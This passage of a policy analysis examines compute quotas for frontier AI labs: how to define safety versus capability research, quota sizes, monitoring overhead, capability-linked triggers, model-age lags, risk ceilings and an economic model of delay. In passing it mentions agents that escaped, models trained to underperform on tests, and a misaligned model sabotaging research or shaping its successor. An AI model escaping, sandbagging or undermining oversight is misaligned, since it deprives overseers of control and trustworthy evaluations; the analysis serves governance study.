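A broad definition makes sense partly because labs can move compute quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its unreleased Astra model into more secure environments after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and those allocated to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI did this for security reasons, not to evade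 a rule, but a cap that covered only Astra-class models would have missed any capability research that moved to other classes.

Over-inclusion can discourage good safety research. Suppose a regulator caps a lab's capability research at 20 million GPU-hours a quarter and counts a 3-million-hour safety project towards the cap because it might also improve the lab's models. The project then leaves 3 million fewer hours for the lab's next model, so managers have a strong reason to cancel it. The exception for narrow safety work protects only projects that would do little to improve the next model. The regulator could fix this by reserving some of the capped hours for projects that may advance both safety and capabilities.

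The Institute for Progress (IFP) would restrict much less. Its danger threshold would apply only to the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. This would leave most capability research unrestricted, which matters to IFP because it stresses the possible benefits of better AI, such as cures for diseases. However, regulators would have to know in advance which activities were dangerous, and a lab could describe a restricted activity as a permitted one.

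### Counting any gain in capability

Westover and Sheffield try to classify research by the kind of activity involved, while Dean and Larsen classify it by its effects. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, so the work on the model that learned to notice its own mistakes would clearly count.

Taken literally, this would leave almost no work that counts as safety or beneficial research, since nearly any study of a model teaches the lab something useful. But Dean and Larsen are less strict when they define their reporting categories. Their category for other research allows "minimal" effects on capability, and their safety category for internal inference excludes only "significant" ones. They admit the definition has many edge cases and say its exact wording matters little, provided that a lab can't get large capability gains from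 compute it reports as something else.

A quota therefore needs a limit on how much a safety project can contribute to capabilities. One way to measure this spillover is by the GPU-hours of ordinary capability research that would have produced the same gain. If a project used a million GPU-hours and the lab learned as much from it about improving its models as it would have from 200,000 GPU-hours of capability research, the spillover would be 20 percent. A regulator could set the limit at, say, 10 percent, although anyone estimating a project's spillover would have to rely heavily on the lab.

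The AI Futures Project assumes a spillover rate of 20 percent in its forecasts. Its proposed floors would give published safety research 25 percent of a lab's compute, which would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. Capability research itself would get only 5 percent, so spillover would double the effective total. At the same rate, the 4 percent in Dean and Larsen's first illustration would add less than one percentage point to the 64 percent that capability research already uses. A tight cap therefore needs a much stricter definition of safety research than a loose cap does. The real spillover rate probably varies a lot between projects, though.

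A rule based on effects also has the timing problem described earlier. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, which is too soon to know what most experiments will lead to. Under their proposal, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and the lab would publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects so that outsiders could see what it had put in that category. It would make sense to let reviewers correct old figures if a training team later adopted a result.

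### Publishing the work instead of judging it

The AI Futures Project wants to avoid most of this sorting. Its proposal, which it says was inspired by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, would require a lab to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the code and results. Auditors would check that the lab had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was really capability research. The project argues that a lab would have little reason to do capability research on this compute, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors.

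This deterrent is limited because the floor is compulsory. The lab has to spend the hours on published work of some kind, and choosing capability research takes no more compute than choosing safety research. Suppose the lab could use a million GPU-hours either for a safety study with no commercial value or to develop a training method that would save it 2 million hours later. Publishing the method would save its rivals hours too, so the lab would gain no lead over them, but its own next model would still arrive sooner. The rule therefore works best on labs that care mainly about staying ahead.

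People who want quotas to slow AI down have a further reason to worry, because a published method can speed up every lab, including those in other countries. The AI Futures Project, which recognises this problem for research in general, favours publishing all AI research under an international agreement but thinks this would be less desirable if the United States did it alone.

The main drawback of the rule is that it could make safety research less useful. If a lab had to publish everything, it might keep its production code and newest algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. Its researchers would then study an older or simpler system than the one the lab actually uses, and could miss problems that appear only in the real one.

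Labs may be unable to publish some of their best safety work. Tan (2026) suggests that they probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never release because it reveals too much about how they make models more capable. One example is work on post-training, the later stage of training in which a lab shapes a model's behaviour. If Tan is right, a floor that counted only published research would give no credit for this work, and labs might do less of it.

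The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise. Labs would publish all results by default, and all code apart from agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that labs still published any capability progress. They would therefore still have to recognise capability progress, at least when a lab wanted to keep something secret. The rule would also need a deadline, since a lab could otherwise gain a year's lead by delaying publication that long.

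Because of these uncertainties, the project would start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if labs effectively used all of it for capabilities research. It would adjust the rules until they produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25 percent.

It also considers a more traditional rule to be competitive with this one. A lab could keep its safety research private, while auditors checked that it really was safety research and estimated how much the lab would gain from using any capability insights in its best models. The regulator would then adjust the floor based on those gains. Researchers could work on the lab's real systems under this rule, but the auditors would have to make all the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

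### Six jobs under the three rules

Suppose a lab uses 100 million GPU-hours in a quarter, including 12 million on the six jobs below. The table applies each rule's general principles. The people who proposed the rules might classify some jobs differently.

| Job and GPU-hours | When in doubt, count it as capability | Any capability gain makes it capability | Published work counts towards the safety floor |
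|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (1 million) | Safety, if the study is narrow | Safety, unless the findings help to train better models | Yes, perhaps without details of the architecture |
| Training a model not to give harmful answers (2 million) | Probably capability, since similar training makes models more useful | Capability, if the model or the lab's methods improve in other ways | Yes, but the lab may not want to reveal its training methods |
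| Misuse classifiers in production (4 million) | Probably not capability | Neither; they have their own category | No, because they process customers' private messages |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities (1 million) | Safety, if the lab uses them only to measure | Safety, unless the results guide capability training | Yes for the results, but some test questions must stay secret |
| AI agents doing alignment research (3 million) | Probably capability, since the work is hard to keep narrow | Depends on what the agents find | Yes, if the lab publishes their code and findings |
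| Public-health modelling (1 million) | Probably not capability | Not capability, if none of the lab's models improve | It would pass a check for publication, though it isn't safety research |

If all six jobs counted towards a floor for safety and beneficial research, the lab would report 12 percent. Without the classifiers and the public-health project, the figure would be 7 percent. If the regulator also classified the agents and the training against harmful answers as capability research, the figure would fall to 2 percent. The publication rule would credit the lab with up to 8 percent if auditors checked only publication, because the public-health project would count.

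The publication rule discourages secret capability research, but it doesn't ensure that the published work is relevant to safety. A lab with little interest in safety could fill its quota with harmless experiments that nobody needs. Someone would still have to check that the work was plausibly relevant to safety, although this is easier to judge than whether it had any effect on capability.

Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can hack into a network, are hard to classify because they measure capability. Under Anthropic's definition they aren't safety evaluations, so a law that gave credit for "safety evaluations" without defining the term might leave them out by accident. The tests can also help a lab improve its models, because testers try to get the best performance out of a model and may discover better ways of using it. A regulator could count the hours spent measuring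 a model as safety work and any training that uses the results as capability research.

The agents are probably the most important case, because they could eventually use far more compute than the others. An agent good at designing alignment experiments is likely to be good at designing other experiments too. It would therefore be sensible to count training such an agent as capability research, even if the lab says it will use the agent only for safety. The hours the trained agent then spends on a safety question could count as safety research if reviewers can see what it was asked to do and who used the results.

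### Whether operating safeguards count

Safeguards that run all the time can use more compute than safety research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the new monitoring adds 20 percent overhead only to OpenAI's riskiest work, and that OpenAI will not charge customers for it. The total compute overhead therefore depends on how much work the system monitors.

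Suppose the lab in the table introduced monitoring with the same overhead. The lab spends 7 million of its 100 million GPU-hours on safety research, not counting the classifiers and the public-health project.

| Work monitored, in GPU-hours | Hours used by the monitors | Safety's share if monitoring counts | Safety's share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 million | 9% | 7% |
| 30 million | 6 million | 13% | 7% |
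| 60 million | 12 million | 19% | 7% |

With a floor of 10 percent, the lab could meet its quota by monitoring 15 million hours of work, without giving its safety researchers any more compute. That might still be a good use of the chips. After its agents escaped in July, OpenAI clearly needed to watch its systems more closely. But monitoring helps control the models a lab already has, while research may be the only way to make much more capable models safe. A floor that covered both would let a lab do more of one by neglecting the other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists them separately, with one heading for monitoring models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) and another for alignment research.

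Monitoring shouldn't count towards a cap on capability research either. If it did, a lab with a cap of 20 million hours that monitored all its capability research would use 3.3 million hours on monitors and have 16.7 million left for the research itself. It could get the 3.3 million hours back for research by switching the monitors off.

Dean and Larsen avoid both problems by listing misuse classifiers separately. In their illustrations, the classifiers' share rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute when the lab moves compute away from capability research. Most of this rise occurs because customer traffic grows from 19 to 51 percent, and more traffic needs more checking. If the classifiers counted as safety work, the lab could claim that half of its increase in safety compute came from serving more customers.

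A regulator that wants more monitoring can require labs to monitor certain kinds of work. This is better than requiring them to use a set number of GPU-hours on monitoring, because under that rule a lab that found a way to do the same monitoring with half the compute would have to waste the rest.

### What counts as beneficial work

Beneficial research usually means work that helps people outside the AI industry, for example in medicine or clean energy. Proposals for quotas inside labs cover it in much less detail than safety research. The AI Futures Project mentions "a broad notion of 'beneficial compute'" as a possible target for a pacing rule, but none of its four main options uses it.

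Beneficial work is also hard to define, because nearly everything that customers pay for benefits someone. In the public-health project in the table, for example, if a health agency pays to use the lab's model, the work is ordinary customer service and needs no quota. If the lab gives the agency free GPU-hours to model an epidemic, it is providing something the agency might not have been able to afford. If the lab trains a more capable general model and says that the model will help with public health, it is doing capability research.

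A useful definition would cover work that has a clear public purpose and would not otherwise have received the compute. It would exclude training the lab's own general-purpose models. This exclusion matters most, because without it a lab could justify almost any training run by saying that the finished model might help cure diseases.

A list of fields, like the one in Britain's call for Isambard-AI projects, is a simpler test. But a project with a good purpose can still be unsafe. Research on how viruses evolve can help vaccine designers and could also help someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous, so a project like that needs a separate safety check.

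Safety and beneficial research should also have separate floors. IFP's choice between applications and safer AI research is reasonable if the aim is to move compute away from something dangerous. But under a single floor, most labs would probably choose applications, since these can win customers and good publicity, and safety research might get nothing.

### Who decides

The people who classify a lab's projects need to understand the work and have no stake in how it is classified. A lab's own staff have the knowledge, but their employer benefits when more of its work counts as safety research. Government officials are more independent but would need time and technical help to understand the experiments.

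Under merit review, experts examine each proposal and decide whether it qualifies. The Center for AI Safety does this for its research cluster, and its rules are unusually strict. It excludes work that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy or reasoning on typical tasks, and work that makes a model safer only by making it generally more capable. Applicants can propose topics outside the Center's suggested list if they justify the effect on safety, and staff consider a team's earlier research when the team asks for more time.

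This probably works better for the Center than it would inside a lab. Most of the Center's applicants have no commercial model to improve, so they gain little by disguising capability research. A lab has much more to gain, and reviewers would need to see confidential details to detect the disguise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan that could help, in which the company plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and monitor key figures, including how Anthropic allocates its compute. Such evaluators could also rule on disputed projects.

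Reviewers with this much discretion could abuse it. The AI Futures Project warns that when risk assessments depend on assessors' judgement, a government can use them to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody can easily prove that the judgement was biased. It considers compute limits safer because they apply equally to every company. But a compute limit loses some of this advantage if officials can decide that one company's interpretability research is safety work and another's is not. Such favouritism would be easier to spot if later reviewers had to follow written decisions on typical cases.

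Labs could avoid much of the sorting by giving compute away. The AI Futures Project would let them meet its safety floor partly or entirely by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Officials would then have to approve a few dozen organisations instead of thousands of experiments, and the donor would not control the results. Officials would need to review these approvals regularly, since an organisation can change its purpose (OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit).

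Outside groups couldn't use that much compute at first. By Epoch AI's estimate, 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 85,000 H100-equivalents, while the Center for AI Safety's cluster has 80 older, slower chips. Nonprofits would have to hire many more people before they could use such a donation well. They also couldn't study the lab's unreleased models unless the lab gave them access along with the chips.

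A lab could therefore keep part of its floor for research that needs its newest models, with outside experts reviewing the projects, and donate the rest as nonprofits grow. An independent committee should choose who receives the donated compute, because a nonprofit might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed the lab if the lab decided whether it got compute.

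## Setting the size of the quota

Even with agreed definitions, a regulator has to choose the size of the quota. Some existing proposals would give safety work between 5 percent and a third of a lab's resources. Others would limit capability research to between 5 and 20 percent of the lab's compute. None of these numbers comes from a calculation of how much safety research is enough.

### Where the numbers come from

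Bengio and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, propose the highest figure, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because this is a share of spending, the invented lab with 1,000 researchers could meet it either by raising its safety teams' compute from 5 million to 43 million GPU-hours a quarter or by moving another 511 people into those teams.

The AI Futures Project suggests that labs use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and, eventually, at least 25 percent for published safety research. It recommends both floors so that labs can keep earning revenue while safety research grows. The two figures are examples, and the project doesn't derive them. It has a clearer reason for starting the safety floor at about 5 percent, which is that little harm would result if labs misused that amount. The project also wants the government and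 labs to pilot a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent soon, partly to work out the rules on publication.

The project ran its floors through a forecasting model, assuming that labs adopted them on reaching "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The projections describe how fast capabilities would advance under the floors, but they don't help much in choosing between 15, 25 and 40 percent for safety, because that choice depends on what the extra research would find.

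Dean and Larsen also use a model to roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. This cap is tighter than the 20 percent in their sample disclosure.

Greenblatt's formula (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) gives a rough check on that estimate. Cutting capability research from 66 percent of compute to 15 percent would slow it to 51 percent of its earlier speed if labour stayed the same, and to 23 percent if AI agents on the capped chips did all the work. If the explosion were otherwise five months away, the delay would be about 5 months in the first case and 17 in the second. If it were a year away, the delays would be about 11 and 41 months. These figures ignore growth in the lab's total compute, which would shorten the delays. A delay of a year is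 plausible, but the length depends heavily on how close the explosion is when the cap begins. Lifland and colleagues put their median dates for AI that fully automates AI research in May 2027 or later that year.

Dean and Larsen think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy, so they don't present 15 percent as a safe level.

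The LessWrong author ptd arrives at 25 percent by analogy with nuclear power. By low estimates, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, and ptd takes the midpoint. The analogy is weak because a plant's safety share results from buying the cooling and containment systems the design needs, not from a percentage set in advance. Those systems are also closer to a lab's monitoring and security than to its research, so if the analogy supports a number at all, that number should cover safeguards and research together.

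| Source | Proposed number | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of research budgets for safety and ethical use | A judgement about priorities |
| AI Futures Project | At least 70% of compute for customers | An example, with a model of its effect on progress |
| AI Futures Project | At least 5% for published safety research, later about 25% | A judgement that 5% is harmless if misused; 25% is an example |
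| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% for capability research | A model that gives a delay of about a year |
| ptd | At least 25% for safety once models are capable enough | An analogy with nuclear plants |

California's SB 27 does not yet specify a percentage for its cap. Lifland and colleagues hope that the bill's cap and limits on new models would together gain about a year, though they call this quite optimistic. They also worry that legislators will choose a weak number.

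### A percentage of what

The same percentage quota can be modest or drastic, depending on whether a regulator applies it to all compute or only to research compute. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, research with little effect on capability gets 4 percent of all compute and capability research gets 64 percent. Research therefore uses 68 percent in total, and the 4 percent is about 6 percent of research compute. Some of that 4 percent may not be safety research, so the increases below are minimums.

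| Floor | Share of all compute | Increase from today's 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all compute | 5% | 1.25 times |
| 25% of research compute | 17% | 4.25 times |
| A third of research compute | 22.7% | 5.7 times |
| 25% of all compute | 25% | 6.25 times |

The figures in the table hold only if research keeps its 68 percent share of total compute. Adding a cap on capability research would shrink a floor set as a percentage of research compute. In the second disclosure, after the lab has moved compute away from capability research, all research uses only 30 percent of the total. A floor of 25 percent of research compute would then require 7.5 percent of the total, less than the 11 percent the lab already gives to research with little effect on capability.

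The drawback of a floor based on all compute is that it might discourage the lab from serving more customers, which many supporters of pacing want it to do. If the lab bought 10 million GPU-hours a quarter solely to serve more customers, a 25 percent floor would require another 2.5 million hours of safety research. All compute in use is still the better base, because a lab can't reduce it by describing research as something else, but the percentage has to be lower than it would be for research compute alone.

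The base also determines whether a lab can meet both of the AI Futures Project's floors, which add up to 95 percent. In the sample disclosure, 7 percent of compute is idle and 4 percent runs the classifiers that check for misuse, which leaves 89 percent. A lab like this could not meet both floors even if it stopped all capability research. It could meet them only if the regulator left idle chips out of the total and counted the classifiers as part of serving customers.

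Because labs' total compute grows so fast, a regulator should consider how many GPU-hours a floor will require when it takes effect, as well as the percentage.

### How much compute safety research can use

If a lab raised safety research from 4 percent of its compute to 25 percent over a year in which its total compute quadrupled, its safety teams would have 25 times as many GPU-hours at the end as at the start. Few teams could plan for that much growth. If they could double the amount of compute they used well every three months, which would be very fast, and the lab's total kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 25 percent after about 16 months.

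Safety research could probably use much more than 4 percent. The AI Futures Project points out that some of it needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or to improve the monitoring of models in use. In the invented lab, a 25 percent floor would give each of the 200 safety researchers 125,000 GPU-hours a quarter, about what researchers outside the safety teams have now. If capability researchers can find good uses for that much, many safety researchers probably can too.

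But adding compute alone would have diminishing returns. As Tadepalli explains, experiments show researchers which of their ideas work, and without researchers there are no experiments worth running. By Greenblatt's formula, giving the same staff 6.25 times the compute would speed up their research by a factor of only 2.3, or between 1.7 and 3.6 with the other exponents Greenblatt finds plausible. The formula describes capability research, so the figures for safety research are even less certain.

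AI agents could change this by providing labour as well as using compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers, and the agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For problems like these, a lab can turn GPU-hours into results with little human labour, because an agent can try a method, measure the failure again and try another.

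Much safety research has no such score. Somebody has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment, and models seem to be poor at this. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so the rerun doesn't show that models are getting worse, but it gives little reason to expect the next generation to solve the problem.

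The two results are consistent, because agents do well when they can measure success and badly when they have to judge an untested proposal. How much this weakness limits a large floor depends on the size of the experiments. Suppose the invented lab has 25 million GPU-hours for safety, its agents write proposals in pairs, and it runs one proposal from each pair.

| Cost of each experiment | Experiments a quarter | Proposals to read | Proposals per safety researcher |
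|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 250 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 2,500 | 5,000 | 25 |
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 25,000 | 50,000 | 250 |

If each experiment uses 100,000 hours, people can easily read every proposal. If the experts' labels are correct, people would choose the better proposal about 193 times out of 250, compared with 150 for the best model. If each experiment uses 1,000 hours, each researcher would have to read about four proposals every working day and have little time left to understand the results. The lab would then have to let models choose, and a lot of the compute would go to the weaker ideas.

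A lab could therefore fill a 25 percent floor fairly soon with large experiments that people choose and automated work on failures it can measure. It would struggle to fill the floor with thousands of small, exploratory studies, which may be where new ideas come from. A large floor could also pull safety research towards whatever can be scored, because that is the easiest way to use the compute. A model that passes all of its deception tests might still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover.

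This favours starting near 5 percent and increasing the floor in steps. If safety teams ask for more compute than they get and their jobs wait longer than capability jobs, the regulator could raise the floor the next quarter. If many hours go unused, it could leave the floor unchanged. The regulator would also have to monitor how many safety researchers the lab employs, because a lab could limit its quota by keeping its safety teams too small to request much compute.

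### Extra time in the wrong place

A fixed-percentage cap adds most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project raises this objection to its own allocation floors. It would rather have the extra months late in the intelligence explosion, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance.

The reason is that research speeds up as models improve, so the early stages of development are longer to begin with, and a constant cap stretches every stage by a similar factor. In the main scenario of Gan's model, a lab that gives half its compute to capability research takes 18 months to go from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts. Over that period, total compute doubles every six months and research on the same compute becomes ten times as fast. Halving the research share cuts research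 speed by about 29 percent. The figures below estimate the size of the effect by adding one assumption to Gan's, that research speeds up by the same percentage with every step in capability.

| Share of compute for capability research | First half of the climb | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| 12.5% throughout | 23.0 months | 3.6 months | 26.6 months |
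| 50% in the first half, 5% in the second | 15.1 months | 7.9 months | 23.0 months |

The constant cap delays the endpoint by 8.6 months, but less than three weeks of that delay comes in the second half of the climb. The late cap delays it by only 5 months, all in the second half. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems, the late cap is much better. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, makes a similar case against pauses because they also fail to maximise the time spent at the critical levels of capability. The post recommends layered limits on research compute that change over time, plus a tax on deployment that begins at a certain capability.

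Slowing down sooner still has advantages, and the AI Futures Project lists several. Regulators and auditors get practice, and an early rule makes a stricter one easier to pass. It may be better for a lab with poor security to stay at a lower capability level while it improves that security, because rivals can copy only what the lab has already built. Plans to act later can also fail, because a government might change its mind, or experts might still be arguing about whether models had reached Automated Coder when the labs passed a more dangerous milestone. In the table, the lab goes through the second half in under three months at full speed, which leaves little time for such an argument.

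### Tying the quota to capability

One reply to the objection is to tie the quota to model capability. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier models regularly and adjust the floors in response. It suggests using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. IFP's plan also starts with a threshold, but one for dangerous kinds of automated research, and leaves the level to later analysis.

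ptd is the only one to give an exact trigger, 205 points on the ECI. It starts from money. The worst nuclear disaster, at Chernobyl, did about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which ptd puts at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. Damage on the scale of Chernobyl is then about seven or eight doublings away, which puts the trigger between 203 and 208.

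Almost every step of this is open to doubt, and ptd calls the conversion heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every 10 points instead of every 5, the trigger would be 238 to 248 by the same reasoning. That is far above 210, the level at which AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything, according to the AI Futures Project's model. The starting point is also uncertain. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in November that the only new part of the attack was the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools, and that the other steps needed no AI. Attributing the whole loss to AI makes the trigger come earlier.

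Even if 205 is right by this reasoning, it is late, only 5 points before 210. ptd admits that 25 percent at that stage is obviously not enough, but defends the number as something labs might agree to and a precedent for stricter commitments.

A single trigger also gives a lab a strong reason to score just below it, because the lab would owe nothing at 204 points and a quarter of its compute at 205. A sliding scale would weaken that incentive. If the floor rose evenly from 5 percent at 170 points to 25 percent at 205, a lab whose model scored 184 would owe 13 percent, and hiding one point would lower its requirement by less than 0.6 percent of its compute. Safety teams would also have time to grow along with their quota.

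Labs might still train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. They could train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden abilities appear, and use AI auditors to search the lab's records for signs of training the model to underperform. Keeping some benchmarks private would also help, since a lab can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen. The tests have to cover unreleased models, because those are the ones the lab uses for research.

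### Limiting which models may do research

A rule on the age of models is another way to gain more time in the later stages of AI development. The AI Futures Project suggests that labs do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. When models improve slowly, this barely slows a lab down. If a model's usefulness for research doubled every year, a nine-month-old model would be 59 percent as useful as the newest one. If it doubled every three months, the old model would be only 12.5 percent as useful. The rule would slow the doubling, so the gap might not get that wide, but the rule would still matter most when progress was fastest. In the project's forecasting model, progress under this rule is therefore faster than under its compute floors at low capability levels, and slower at high ones.

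The rule would also probably give the public each model before the lab could use it for research, so society would have longer to respond. A misaligned model would have to wait before it could sabotage the lab's work or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI research will speed up much have less reason to object, since the rule would have little effect if they are right.

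Amodei has proposed a milder version, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Lifland estimates that it would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if the company kept it up throughout the explosion. In both cases the second milestone is delayed by longer than the wait, because delaying one generation of models also delays the next. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to an estimate that Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

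These are median estimates from wide ranges, and the 60-to-90-day figure generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Still, the same group estimates that the 15 percent cap would gain about a year, compared with a few months for the waiting period. elifland and romeo would combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later.

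An age rule also needs a good definition of the models it covers. SB 27 includes an age rule, with the length of the lag left blank, but it exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are probably improving fast enough that a new model below this threshold could already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A lab could then use the new small model for its research and lose almost nothing.

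### A ceiling on risk instead

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option would limit risk directly, rather than indirectly through compute shares or waiting periods. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each lab's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the lab would have to keep that estimate below a set level.

In its example, the project supposes that an explosion at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower that chance to around 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. With three frontier companies, that comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. The project stresses that it made up these inputs.

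A monthly ceiling of 1 percent keeps the combined risk near 40 percent only if the explosion is short. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 42 percent after 18 months, but 60 percent after 30. The rule is meant to slow the explosion down, so a regulator that wanted to stay near 40 percent would have to lower the monthly ceiling as the explosion was expected to last longer, to a little under 0.6 percent for 30 months. A limit on the total risk would avoid this problem.

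One percent is also a very high risk to permit. The project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. A single lab's ceiling, spread over the hours in a month, is nearly 14,000 times higher per hour, and the catastrophe would be the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The project thinks labs might find even this limit extremely difficult to meet, because models would be changing so quickly.

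A risk ceiling rewards some precautions that a compute cap discourages. If a safer training method needed ten times the compute, a lab that chose it under a cap would use up ten times as much of its allowance. Under a risk ceiling, the safer method could allow the lab to continue, as could extra monitoring or withdrawing a model after researchers catch it trying to influence its successor. A lab with strong evidence of safety could also move faster and use its better models for safety research.

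But nobody can yet measure the risk well enough. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's report on risks at the labs contains no numerical estimates. Suppose three assessors put a lab's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. The average is 1.2 percent, so the lab would have to slow down. Without the third assessor, the average would be 0.35 percent and the lab could continue, so it would have a strong incentive to pressure that assessor. A monthly ceiling also does little to encourage research whose benefits come years later, which a safety floor can support.

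In August, the project called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but recommended starting with simpler rules. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland disagreed in December, saying that caps on research compute are more promising for now. A regulator can check a 15 percent cap against a log of GPU-hours, even if the figure is partly a guess, whereas a 1 percent risk ceiling depends on a measurement that doesn't exist yet.

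## Choosing where the extra safety compute comes from

Setting a minimum share of compute for safety research doesn't determine which other use has to shrink. OpenAI's pledge left that choice to managers. The AI Futures Project's two minimums determine it indirectly, because a lab that must keep 70 percent of its compute for customers can reach 25 percent for safety only by cutting capability research.

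Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built what seems to be the only formal model of this choice. It compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much risk a lab removes for each unit of service that customers lose. The risks are assumed inputs, so the results follow from a set of beliefs about AI and are not forecasts.

### The lab in the model

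The model covers one lab during a takeoff, the period from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

A regulator can move compute into safety, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months of average service. The shift may delay any level of capability by at most 12 months, because a rival might overtake the lab if it waited longer.

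| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 18 months | The AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder version | The same example; a forecasting group's estimate for the milder version |
| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40%, or 10% in the milder version | Gan's reading of the project's 40% |
| Growth of the lab's compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative |
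| Shares of compute | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed |
| Research speed and quality of service at the end | 10 times the start | Assumed |

"Catastrophe" here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure gives the growth rate some support. It rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). But Anthropic was growing unusually fast, and Gan treats its rate as a fast case.

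### How fast research goes with less compute

Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Its pace follows this equation:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the capability the lab has reached, and φ(F) is how productive research is at that level. φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models do research faster. K is the lab's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so x × K is research compute. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to research compute. If ε were 1, halving research compute would halve the pace. Gan sets it at one half, so the pace scales with the square root of research compute.

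If the lab cuts capability research's share of its compute from 50 percent to 20 percent, that research keeps 40 percent of the compute it had. The formula takes the square root of 0.4, which is about 0.63, so the pace falls to about 63 percent of the original. Gan calculates the finishing date for a share of 25 percent, and the other rows below apply the same formula.

| Share for capability research | Pace, compared with full speed | End of the takeoff | Delay |
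|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Month 18 | None |
| 25% | 71% | Month 22.1 | 4.1 months |
| 20% | 63% | Month 23.5 | 5.5 months |
| 5% | 32% | Month 33.1 | 15.1 months |

The delays are shorter than the drop in pace alone would cause, because the lab's compute keeps doubling. At 63 percent of full speed, the takeoff would last 28.5 months if the lab never got another chip. But a slowed lab reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed. Even so, a constant share of 5 percent would break the 12-month limit. The lowest constant share that meets it is about 7.7 percent.

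### How safety research lowers the risk

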